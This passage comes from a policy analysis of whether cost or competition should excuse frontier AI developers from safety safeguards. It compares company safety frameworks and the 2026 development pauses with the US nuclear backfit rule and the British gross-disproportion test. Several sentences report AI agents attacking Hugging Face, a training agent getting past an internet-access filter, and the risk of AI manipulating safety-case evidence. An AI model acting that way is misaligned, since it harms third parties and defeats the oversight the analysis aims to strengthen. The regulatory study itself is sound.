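A comparison across companies points the same way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12. On risk governance, which includes audits and board oversight, that hypothetical company would score 75%, against a median of 20%. On risk analysis and evaluation it would score only 28%, against a median of 17%. The researchers suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while some methods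 of analysing AI risk may still be under development. (The scores measure written commitments and not their quality, and companies may do more or less than they write.)

How often developers must test is a separate, mostly economic problem. Anthropic once required comprehensive assessments after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. It lengthened the interval to six months in 2024 because the shorter one led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. More staff might have solved this, if enough qualified people existed.

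An inconclusive evaluation does not have to excuse a developer from the safeguards that the evaluation could have triggered. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. A law could require developers to do the same.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. The easiest one to make is that the model is too weak to cause the harm in question. As models improve, that argument fails, and the developer has to show that its controls would contain the model or that the model would not attempt harm. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the safety case and may be able to manipulate the evidence.

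A developer might therefore honestly say that it cannot produce a convincing safety case. But a safety-case requirement is supposed to stop a model when the developer cannot show that the model is acceptably safe, so an exemption on that ground would defeat the requirement's purpose.

A safety case before training is harder still, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. But OpenAI came close to producing part of one in August 2026. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Meanwhile, it was running smaller experiments to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of how the model would behave. A regulator could reasonably ask other developers for similar evidence.

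### Outside audits

Developers' objections to outside audits are more about the availability of auditors than about money. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if the company decides that a model warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". Anthropic has argued that broad external review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by committing to hire reviewers, which would credibly signal demand.

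The reply is persuasive. Auditors are scarce partly because nobody has to use them. A legal requirement would create demand, though enough competent firms might take a year or two to appear. That delay would justify a later starting date but hardly a permanent exemption.

Confidentiality also looks manageable. Since July, Anthropic has let several reviewers examine different unredacted parts of its risk reports, as long as at least one reviewer sees each part. No single outsider then needs to know all of the company's secrets, but a reviewer who sees only one part could miss a problem that involves several.

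### The claim that rivals make a safeguard unaffordable

A developer could claim that competition makes a safeguard impracticable because it can afford the safeguard's cost, c, but not that cost plus the business, L, that it would lose to less careful rivals if it were the only one to adopt the safeguard. If the most the developer can bear is K, the claim is that c ≤ K < c + L. For example, the safeguard might cost $200 million and the lost business might be worth $900 million, while the developer can bear at most $600 million.

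If a law imposes the safeguard on every rival, L falls to nearly zero and the claim no longer holds. The argument therefore supports a uniform rule much better than it supports exempting one company. Each exemption also strengthens the argument, because the exempt company becomes a rival without the safeguard that other developers can complain about. The part of L that comes from developers outside the law's reach, mainly in other countries, would remain. To test that part, an authority would need evidence of how far behind those developers are and how many customers would switch to them.

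Anthropic's own argument is mostly about safety, not affordability. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, those others would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time, in remarks that PC Gamer reproduces, that he doubted unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

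In a two-part test, this argument concerns the benefit of a pause, not its burden. The developer accepts that a pause would reduce the risk from its own models but denies that it would reduce the risk to the world. That could be true, but it rests on the developer's belief that it is more responsible than its rivals. Every developer can believe this about itself, and an authority could hardly verify it. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

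### Competitor clauses in company policies

Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in stages. According to GovAI, the original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version removed the emergency requirement and let the company loosen its restrictions if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised in that case to press the US government for regulation.

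Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, reversed the default. Anthropic now commits to a lower level of protection regardless of what others do, and in two situations it commits to delay development if it falls short of a higher level. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable "highly capable" model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second commitment therefore doesn't apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that argument. Version 3.4 keeps both commitments, and since April Anthropic has also said that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

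OpenAI's stronger commitments apply by default, unlike Anthropic's. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming the facts. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. When nobody knows much about the other developer's safeguards, OpenAI's commitments therefore remain in force, while Anthropic's do not take effect.

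Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared. One weakness is that the minimum depends on the worst competitor, since OpenAI need only be somewhat safer than that company. Another is that the risk comparison gets easier to pass as the world becomes more dangerous. Suppose a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 1% to 3%. If OpenAI then relaxes its requirements and adds another 0.2 percentage points, the increase may look minor next to 3%, but it is a fifth of the original risk. If ten developers each did the same, they would add two percentage points in total. Stelling and colleagues warn that safety standards can weaken collectively in this way when companies measure risk relative to competitors.

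Rivals' conduct may also affect OpenAI's decisions without any public announcement. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group could therefore accept a weaker safeguard without anyone formally changing the requirement.

Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the collective-action problem is real. They think admitting the constraint was better than keeping a promise the company would not have honoured. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very burdensome duties. But they expect the change to make the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a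 published report of high risk would attract less attention. They also argue that Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation if the real problem is collective action.

Conversely, under the same policy, if a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at comparable or lower effort or cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. This idea is useful for regulators because it treats one company's success as evidence that others can succeed. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that when one company commits to a measure in writing, others find it harder to call the measure impractical. By their count, a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 51% overall, compared with a median of 18%.

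### What the pauses of 2026 show

Pausing is always technically possible, so a developer can object to it only on economic or competitive grounds. Many developers had already promised to pause under certain conditions. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that nine of 12 company policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Anthropic's policy included both, but the company dropped its commitment to pause two months later.

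OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 had two causes. In July its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly and reviewed the other workloads one by one. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework.

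Later that month OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and many other Astra workloads were still waiting on 18 August to move to more secure systems. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused again in late September, without announcing an end date, after an agent in training got past a filter on internet access.

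These events count against the claim that a leading developer cannot practicably stop at all. OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals to promise the same. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

But the pauses were short and partial, and the companies chose when to begin and end them. OpenAI kept training smaller models throughout the August hold. It also had private reasons to stop, since another escape by its agents could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers. Those reasons would be weaker for a risk that falls mainly on strangers. Anthropic paused at about the same time, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens to a developer that stops for six months while its closest rival continues.

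OpenAI also decided for itself which safeguards would be adequate. Its framework called for a halt to further development of any model at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but it had not yet specified them when it published the framework in 2025, a gap that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized. By the time the company formally placed Astra at that level, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had written new security controls and resumed the work that met them. A developer can more easily bear a duty whose content it sets itself, so OpenAI's compliance is weak evidence that it could bear a pause on a regulator's terms.

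### Costs and automation

Public figures for the cost of frontier safety work are scarce. Anthropic described the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable, and OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but neither gave an amount. The most useful number is OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). The company applies the system to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model.

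The effect on the whole budget depends on how much of the computing needs monitoring. If a developer spends $2 billion a year on computing and monitors a quarter of it, the overhead is $100 million, or 5% of the total. Monitoring costs roughly scale with a developer's activity, but the cost of a secure building does not, so it would be a far greater burden for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 than for the largest developers. A $50 million facility would cost the smaller company 10% of its revenue, but a company with $20 billion in revenue only 0.25%.

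*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites estimates that an average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, and that in nuclear plants, quality requirements make up 41% of what the steel costs and 23% of what the concrete costs. Like the nuclear figures, OpenAI's 20% applies to one input and not to the whole product. It is a substantial expense, but it falls far short of proving hardship.

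In the paper, which the Institute for Law and AI published in January, O'Keefe and Frazier mainly argue that such costs will change as AI improves. They expect future systems to run safety evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for security incidents and notify regulators, all cheaply and with little human help. A reporting duty that is too expensive for a developer one year might be affordable the next. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a regulation would take effect only once AI tools could bring the cost of complying below a set level.

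The prediction is most convincing for paperwork and repeated testing. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish these administrative costs from the substantive cost of changing a product. The law professor Paul Ohm has argued that the burden will fall close to zero, while O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain after automation. AI might help design a secure data centre, but the developer still has to build it, and automation cannot recover revenue lost during a pause. OpenAI's monitoring system already relies heavily on automated investigators but still uses a fifth as much computing as the activity it monitors.

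A trigger could also impose a duty too late, because the AI systems that make compliance cheap may be the same ones whose dangers the law is meant to address. A delay is tolerable for a quarterly report, where it means a few missing documents, but with weight security, someone could steal the first dangerous model before the duty to protect it begins.

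## What happens when a regulator must first show a substantial safety benefit?

If the law makes the regulator prove that a safety measure is worth its cost, some measures never become requirements, so firms don't need exemptions from them. This is pattern (a). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has worked under a version of it since 1985. In the best-known dispute, the NRC's staff recommended radiation filters after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but the Commission, its governing body, never required them.

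### The steps of the backfit rule

A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that the NRC requires after approving the plant. Utilities and the NRC used to disagree about what counted as a backfit. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, concluded that the NRC needed a precise definition and that a designated official should approve each backfit based on a documented analysis showing a substantial increase in protection.

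The current rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* section (10 CFR 50.109), has four steps:

1. The NRC decides whether the change is a backfit. It is one if it results from a new or amended regulation, or from a new staff interpretation of an old one.
2. The NRC checks for exceptions. It skips the remaining steps if the plant needs the change to comply with existing rules, its licence or the operator's own written commitments. It also skips them if the public would lack adequate protection without the change, or if the NRC is redefining how much protection is adequate.
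3. Otherwise, the NRC must find that the change would substantially increase overall protection of public health and safety, or of national security.
4. It must also find that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at the plant in question.

Steps 3 and 4 are separate, so even a very cheap measure can fail if its safety benefit is too small. In 1993 the Commission said that "substantial" means significant in a large amount, extent or degree, and that it would not ordinarily expect backfits with a small benefit to be required, whatever they cost. Under the British gross-disproportion standard, by contrast, a firm would normally have to adopt a measure that did a little good for almost no money. The Commission added that the standard should not block worthwhile improvements, and that staff could use qualitative arguments as well as numbers to show a substantial increase in safety.

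The costs include downtime and construction delay. Lost electricity, which is a product benefit, therefore counts against a backfit.

The rule also bars the NRC from delaying licensing decisions while it analyses a backfit. For the operator, this has much the same effect as an automatic stay. But in an emergency covered by one of the exceptions, the NRC can order the change immediately and document its reasons afterwards.

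### How the courts took cost out of adequate protection

The first version of the rule, issued in 1985, did not clearly separate adequate protection from optional improvements. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued and argued that the Atomic Energy Act never allows the NRC to consider economic costs, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The court struck the rule down in August 1987 on a narrower ground. The rule had let costs influence the standard of adequate protection, which the Act forbids, according to the court's 1989 opinion, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*.

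The NRC issued a new version of the rule in 1988 that excluded cost from that standard and applied the cost test only to protection beyond it. The court upheld this version in July 1989. According to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989), a case summary from a legal publisher, the judges found that the NRC had responded specifically to the first version's weaknesses.

Under the exception, the NRC must now require any change a plant needs to provide adequate protection, regardless of cost. When several methods would be adequate, the operator ordinarily chooses one, but if the NRC has to choose, it may consider cost.

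This arrangement depends heavily on the word "adequate", which the rule does not define. In 2012, the NRC's staff warned against calling a measure necessary for adequate protection only because it had failed the cost test. They wanted the Commission to settle adequacy first, without considering costs. Operators can also dispute whether a measure is necessary for adequate protection. After Fukushima, the NRC drafted a broader rule on extreme accidents that included a requirement to assess radiation doses from several sources at once. A commenter objected that the agency had not shown the requirement to be necessary for adequate protection and therefore had to provide a backfit analysis. The NRC removed the requirement, according to its *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment*.

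### The averted-dose calculation

The reactors that melted down at Fukushima had Mark I containments, an early General Electric design. A containment is the sealed structure meant to keep radioactive material in, and operators may have to vent it before rising pressure breaks it. In March 2012 the NRC ordered more reliable vents at the 31 US reactors with Mark I or similar Mark II containments, and treated the order as a matter of adequate protection.

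If a vent is opened after the fuel has melted, it releases radioactive material along with the gas. In November the staff therefore sent the Commission SECY-12-0157, NRC's *Consideration of Additional Requirements for Containment Venting Systems for Boiling Water Reactors* (2012). One option was to strengthen the vents so they would still work after core damage, at about $2 million per reactor. Another was to add a filter as well, bringing the cost to about $15 million. The staff recommended the filter.

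An enclosure to the paper, NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, shows how the staff valued the health benefit. The formula is:

Benefit = f × ΔD × V × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

Here f is the frequency of severe accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), and ΔD is the population dose the measure averts per accident. Dose is measured in person-rem, so 1,000 people who each receive one rem of radiation receive 1,000 person-rem in total. V is the dollar value of averting one person-rem. The last term converts an annual benefit over the reactor's remaining life, T, into a present value at discount rate r.

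The staff assumed one severe accident in 50,000 reactor-years, or f = 0.00002. Their simulations gave an average of 10.2 person-rem per reactor-year without the new equipment and 2.0 with a filter. The difference, 8.2, is f × ΔD, so the filter would avert about 410,000 person-rem per accident. With V at $2,000, a discount rate of 3% and 25 years left, the last term is 17.6. The health benefit is 8.2 × $2,000 × 17.6, or roughly $290,000 per reactor.

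The staff added the doses that workers would avoid and the damage to property:

| Per reactor | Stronger vents | Filtered vents |
|---|---|---|
| Public dose averted | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| Workers' dose averted | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Offsite property saved | $348,000 | $600,000 |
| Onsite property saved | $268,000 | $430,000 |
| Total benefit | $777,000 | $1,339,000 |
| Total cost, including upkeep and NRC work | $2,027,000 | $16,127,000 |
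| Cost divided by benefit | 2.6 | 12 |
| Total benefit if accidents are ten times as frequent | $7.8 million | $13.4 million |

On these figures, the filter fails the cost-benefit test by a wide margin, and it would still fail if accidents were ten times as likely. It would break even if there were about one accident every 4,200 reactor-years. Some stakeholders told the staff that filters might cost two or three times the estimate.

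The dollar value assigned to a person-rem hardly affects the result. In 2012 the NRC staff were considering raising it to $4,000, and the NRC has since raised it to a little over $5,000. At that value, the filter's total benefit would be about $1.8 million. The value would have to reach nearly $100,000 for the filter's benefit to equal its cost.

The assumed size of the accident matters far more. Offsite damage came to $850 million in one representative simulation and $33 billion in a deliberately pessimistic one, in which water and sprays inside the plant captured little of the radioactive material. Averting the larger loss would be worth $11.6 million per reactor instead of $600,000. The staff's most pessimistic dose estimate, at $4,000 per person-rem, adds $5.6 million. With the onsite savings, the filter's benefits would total about $17.7 million and exceed its cost, with no change in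 the assumed frequency of accidents.

### The staff's case beyond the numbers

Because the best estimates were so unfavourable, the staff relied on qualitative factors. The main one was defence in depth, the principle of using several independent barriers so that no single failure causes a disaster. The staff also listed uncertainty about accident frequencies, the risk of hydrogen explosions, accidents that affect several reactors at one site, and the use of filters abroad.

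They did not argue that adequate protection required a filter. They judged that delaying core damage and evacuating people would keep the risk to public health small. Evacuation would not protect homes and farms from contamination, but the NRC did not consider such economic losses when it judged adequate protection. Contaminated land therefore counted only in the cost-benefit part of the test.

The usual method of screening for a substantial benefit did not suit filters either. It measures reductions in the chance of core damage, but a filter helps only after the core is damaged. Senior managers decided to proceed to the cost-benefit analysis anyway, as the guidance allowed.

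An NRC memo shows that in January 2013 the Commission asked its staff for earlier cases in which qualitative reasons had justified a requirement that quantitative analysis did not support. Qualitative arguments had some precedent, since an NRC table of past rules lists part of a 2011 rule on emergency preparedness as a cost-justified improvement with a qualitative justification.

### The vote and the end of the filter proposal

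In March 2013 the commissioners voted 4–1 against ordering filters. According to Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear group, three of the four preferred to pursue filtering through a longer rulemaking, and the fourth, Kristine Svinicki, opposed the order. Chairwoman Allison Macfarlane supported the staff. Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013) quotes her calling the measure "a prudent and appropriate safety enhancement".

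The Commission did require the stronger vents, in an order of June 2013. It was to consider filters and other ways of confining radioactive material in the rulemaking. Industry and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety had wanted a similar approach, a performance standard that each plant could meet in its own way. The nuclear news blog Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire reported in *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents* (2012) that the staff thought this approach would work but take too long.

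In August 2015, after a further staff paper, SECY-15-0085, the Commission told the staff to stop the rulemaking, which had lasted 29 months and produced no filter requirement. The blog's *Hardened Vents and Filtration* (2017) reproduces the NRC's account of that decision.

### Did the test work?

One reading is that the test prevented a large expense of little value. Filters at all 31 reactors would have cost about $500 million, for an expected benefit of about $42 million. Cheaper measures also dealt with much of the danger. The staff noted that pumping water onto molten fuel greatly reduces releases, and they assumed plants could already do this. Power Magazine quotes Doug True, an engineering executive, as saying that the major problem at Fukushima was getting the vents open, which a filter would not have solved. The magazine reports that many people saw the decision as a victory for the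 industry, but that an industry lawyer denied the industry had opposed filters.

Critics argue that the calculation could not properly account for a rare catastrophe. Pilgrim Watch, a citizens' group in Massachusetts, told the NRC that its tools for estimating accident risk were inadequate. Beyond Nuclear (2014) accused the agency of ignoring independent experts to protect a struggling industry. A catastrophe has little weight in the calculation because its cost is multiplied by a low probability. A $33 billion accident once in 50,000 reactor-years is an expected loss of only $660,000 per reactor per year. If the true frequency were ten times the staff's estimate, the chance of at least one severe accident at the 31 reactors in 25 years would be about 14% instead of 1.5%. Nobody could have determined from the US operating record which frequency was correct.

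The critics are right about the uncertainty, but the Commission did not decide the case by the formula alone. The stronger vents also failed the cost-benefit test, with costs 2.6 times their benefits on the staff's best estimates, and the Commission still required them. It would not require a measure whose costs were 12 times its benefits. The rule thus left the commissioners room for judgement, which they used to require the cheaper measure.

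Whether they were right about filters depends largely on how much radioactive material would escape in a real accident. The first reading is stronger if one trusts the representative simulations. A regulator that could require filters unless the operators proved them a waste of money might well have reached a different decision from the same evidence.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC last amended section 50.109 in July 2024 and had not changed it again by mid-July 2026. But the government has been changing related rules. In May 2025 President Trump signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order directing the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for requiring design changes once construction is under way.

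The NRC responded on 1 July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would limit NRC-initiated changes to reactors that use a pre-approved design or a factory manufacturing licence. The NRC can currently change a certified design to increase standardisation, but the proposal would remove that justification, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expects the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

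The same proposal would extend a hardship exemption to every requirement in the NRC's section on codes and standards. The exemption already lets operators depart from many of the NRC's engineering codes. To get it, an operator must ask and show that compliance would cause hardship without a compensating increase in quality or safety.

Two other parts of the executive order could affect backfits more. One directs the NRC to consider the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety, so its decisions would take in far more of the product's benefits than the cost of downtime does. The other tells the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, under which even very small doses of radiation are harmful in proportion to their size. Much of the long-term dose in the filter analysis came from people returning home to lightly contaminated areas. If the NRC stopped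 counting very low doses, the calculated benefit of many safety measures would fall even if the backfit rule stayed the same. It has not gone that far. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) explains that the radiation rule proposed in July would drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" but leave the dose limits unchanged.

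### A regulator of AI without accident frequencies

An AI regulator that had to follow the backfit rule would struggle to estimate f. The NRC based its estimate on plant examinations, risk models and engineering judgement about reactors, which change slowly over decades. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and incidents with one generation of models may be weak evidence about the next.

The regulator could instead calculate how much risk a measure would have to remove to break even. The earlier $300 million security programme, which guarded against $100 billion of harm, breaks even if it lowers the chance of that harm by 0.3 percentage points. If the harm could reach $1 trillion, 0.03 points would be enough. Experts who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below such a threshold. But they would have to examine the assumed size of the harm as carefully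 as its probability, because the assumed size mattered most for the filters.

The choice of T can also determine the outcome. A filter provides its benefit over 25 years, which multiplies the annual figure by 17.6. For a model on the market for one year, the multiplier is about 1. The calculation should cover the life of the safeguard, because a secure data centre or a trained monitoring team will also protect the developer's later models. A regulator that tested each safeguard against a single model would reject many worthwhile ones.

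Without good frequencies, the adequate-protection exception becomes the most important part of the design. If a legislature copied only the two-part test, the regulator could not impose any duty without justifying its cost. The statute would need to set a minimum level of protection that applies whatever the cost, and state which harms it covers. The NRC's treatment of contaminated land shows what can happen when a statute doesn't specify those harms. If an AI law's minimum covered only deaths and injuries, measures to prevent a purely financial catastrophe, such as a cyberattack on the banking system, would have to pass the cost test.

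The exception for written commitments would also need adapting. The NRC can hold an operator to its commitments without showing again that they are worth the cost. California's SB 53 lets a frontier developer rewrite the commitments in its own safety framework, so an exception modelled on the NRC's would achieve little there unless the regulator had to approve any weakening of the framework.

Finally, the statute should specify whether qualitative evidence alone can be enough. For AI, that evidence might be a test in which a model evades its controls, or a security exercise in which outsiders copy its weights. The NRC's guidance allowed qualitative arguments, but the staff could not know in advance how much weight the commissioners would give them. Staff at an AI regulator who faced the same uncertainty might drop a proposal before it came to a vote.

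## What happens when cost excuses a firm only if it is grossly disproportionate?

Under pattern (b), gross disproportion, British law requires an employer to take a safety measure unless the employer proves that the measure's cost would far exceed its safety benefit. The US nuclear backfit rule would usually not require a measure that costs three times its benefit, but British law can. The test leaves many questions unanswered, including how bad the worst accident could be, and for AI that estimate can decide whether a measure is required.

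### From a coal mine to the criminal law

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and escaped liability only by showing that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost counts for less as the risk grows. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), still treats *Edwards* as the key case in its guidance for inspectors.

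Parliament built the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 around the same idea. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and breaking that duty is a crime. Section 40 reverses the usual burden of proof, so an employer that claims it could not reasonably have done more has to prove it. Without section 40, prosecutors would have to prove that some further measure was practicable and worth its cost.

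The European Commission thought even this was too lenient and sued the United Kingdom in 2005. It argued that an EU directive made employers responsible for any harm at work, except in unforeseeable or exceptional circumstances. It also objected to weighing cost at all, because the directive's preamble says safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. The British government replied that the defence was narrow and that courts ignored the employer's financial position when they applied it.

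In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case. HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) presented the ruling as an endorsement of British law, which slightly overstates it. The judges held that the directive did not require liability without fault. They also found that the Commission had not explained what its "absolute" duty would demand, since it had conceded that employers need not eliminate every risk. The Commission lost because it had not proved its case, and the judges did not decide that gross disproportion is the right measure of safety.

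In its news release, HSE also compared Britain's rate of 1.1 workplace deaths per 100,000 workers with the EU's rate of 2.5, using 2003 figures. A country can evidently have this test and a good safety record, but the comparison can't show that the test caused the record, because countries also differ in their industries and in how strictly they enforce the law.

### The disproportion factor

As a formula, a firm must take a measure unless

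C > D × B

where C is the measure's cost, B is the value of the risk it averts, and D is the disproportion factor. If D is 1, the formula is an ordinary cost-benefit gate. If D is 10, the firm must spend up to £10 for every £1 of safety benefit.

HSE has no algorithm for choosing D, and it notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says only that D can be anything above 1 and should rise with the risk. Its inspectors have rules of thumb, and those for nuclear sites start from figures HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. For an explosion that could kill 20 people, HSE calls a factor above 10 unlikely, but slides from a meeting of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, UKOPA (2006),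 put the practical ceiling at about 30.

The method remains in use. The same association reissued its guide, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), in January with new examples and an updated value for preventing a death. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test.)

HSE also limits which costs a firm may include in C. The firm can count installation, training, maintenance and lost production, but only its own costs, and it must subtract any savings from the measure. If a shutdown only postpones production, the firm can count little more than the interest on the delayed production. If a measure looks too expensive because of lost production, the firm must show that it would still be too expensive if the work were done during planned maintenance.

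Under these limits, a frontier developer could count the revenue it lost while installing a safeguard, but not the loss to customers who had to wait for the model. The calculation would therefore leave out most of the product's benefit. A claim of economic impracticability based on the developer's finances would also fail, because HSE disregards whether a particular firm can afford a measure.

HSE does not let a firm use the formula to reject established good practice, unless the firm's alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. A firm also cannot use the formula to justify a risk that HSE considers intolerably high. HSE says most of its judgements probably involve comparing a firm with relevant good practice, so few employers ever calculate D.

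### HSE's chemical-plant example

HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year. The table shows the casualties HSE assumes, its 2003 values for preventing them, and the expected loss over the plant's life.

| Casualties | Value of preventing each | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
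| 40 permanent injuries | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| 100 serious injuries | £20,500 | £512 |
| 200 slight injuries | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | £9,283 |

An explosion would cause about £37 million of harm to people, but the chance of one over 25 years is 0.025%, so eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. With D at 10, HSE concludes that it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000, and that a firm would have to justify using a smaller factor.

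This is a coarse first screening. It leaves out environmental damage and evacuation costs, which HSE allows in a full analysis. It also ignores discounting, which would reduce the £9,283 somewhat because the benefit is spread over 25 years. Discounting would not change a cost paid at the start, but it would shrink later costs faster than the benefit, because HSE's 2003 figures discount future health benefits at most 1.5% a year and future costs at least 3.5%.

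Uncertainty can raise the limit further. HSE warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. Unless the firm has already used the most cautious values, a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor is not compelling evidence that the measure is impracticable. On that reasoning, a firm that refused to spend £200,000 at this plant would have a weak defence, even though that is more than 21 times the calculated benefit.

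### A smaller multiplier in US water law

US environmental regulation provides an example of an agency lowering D. In 1972 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make power plants use the "best technology available" to limit the harm from their cooling-water intakes, which crush fish against screens and suck smaller organisms into the cooling system.

The EPA required new plants to match the results of closed-cycle cooling, which reuses its water, but asked less of existing plants. According to *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper, Inc* (Garrett, 2009), closed-cycle cooling would have cost existing plants nine times as much as the rule the EPA chose. *Why the Supreme Court Decision Upholding Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Dorf, 2009) puts the reduction in harm at about 98% for new plants and 80–95% for existing ones. The EPA also offered a variance to any existing plant that could prove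 its costs would be "significantly greater than" the benefits.

Environmental groups and several states challenged the rule. A federal appeals court held that the statute did not allow cost-benefit analysis, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2009. *Clean Water Act* (2009), a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, sets out the reasoning. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the "best" technology could reasonably mean the most efficient one. In his view, the EPA was only trying to avoid "extreme disparities between costs and benefits".

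Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that the EPA could consider cost. But the agency had previously excused plants only if the costs were "wholly disproportionate" to the benefits, and he thought it had not adequately explained why it changed that test. He would have sent the rule back.

Neither phrase has an official number, but suppose that "wholly disproportionate" means a D of 10 and "significantly greater" means a D of 2. A plant that would have to spend $50 million to protect $10 million worth of fish must spend it under the first test but is excused under the second. Lowering D from 10 to 2 excuses only the measures that cost between two and ten times their benefit. The stronger vents that the NRC ordered after Fukushima cost 2.6 times their estimated benefit, so they would be compulsory at a D of 10 but not at 2.

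A large D also protects against an underestimate of B. If an analyst values the benefit at half its true size, a measure that is worth its cost will still pass easily with D at 10 but may fail with D at 1. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that environmental benefits are particularly hard to express in money, and that Congress therefore usually decides for itself whether an agency may use cost-benefit analysis. The benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe is even harder to express in money.

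Dorf explains that a plant granted the variance still had to come "as close as practicable" to the standard. A frontier AI law could include the same condition, so a developer that could not afford a fully isolated data centre would still have to buy the protections it could justify.

### An illustrative calculation for AI

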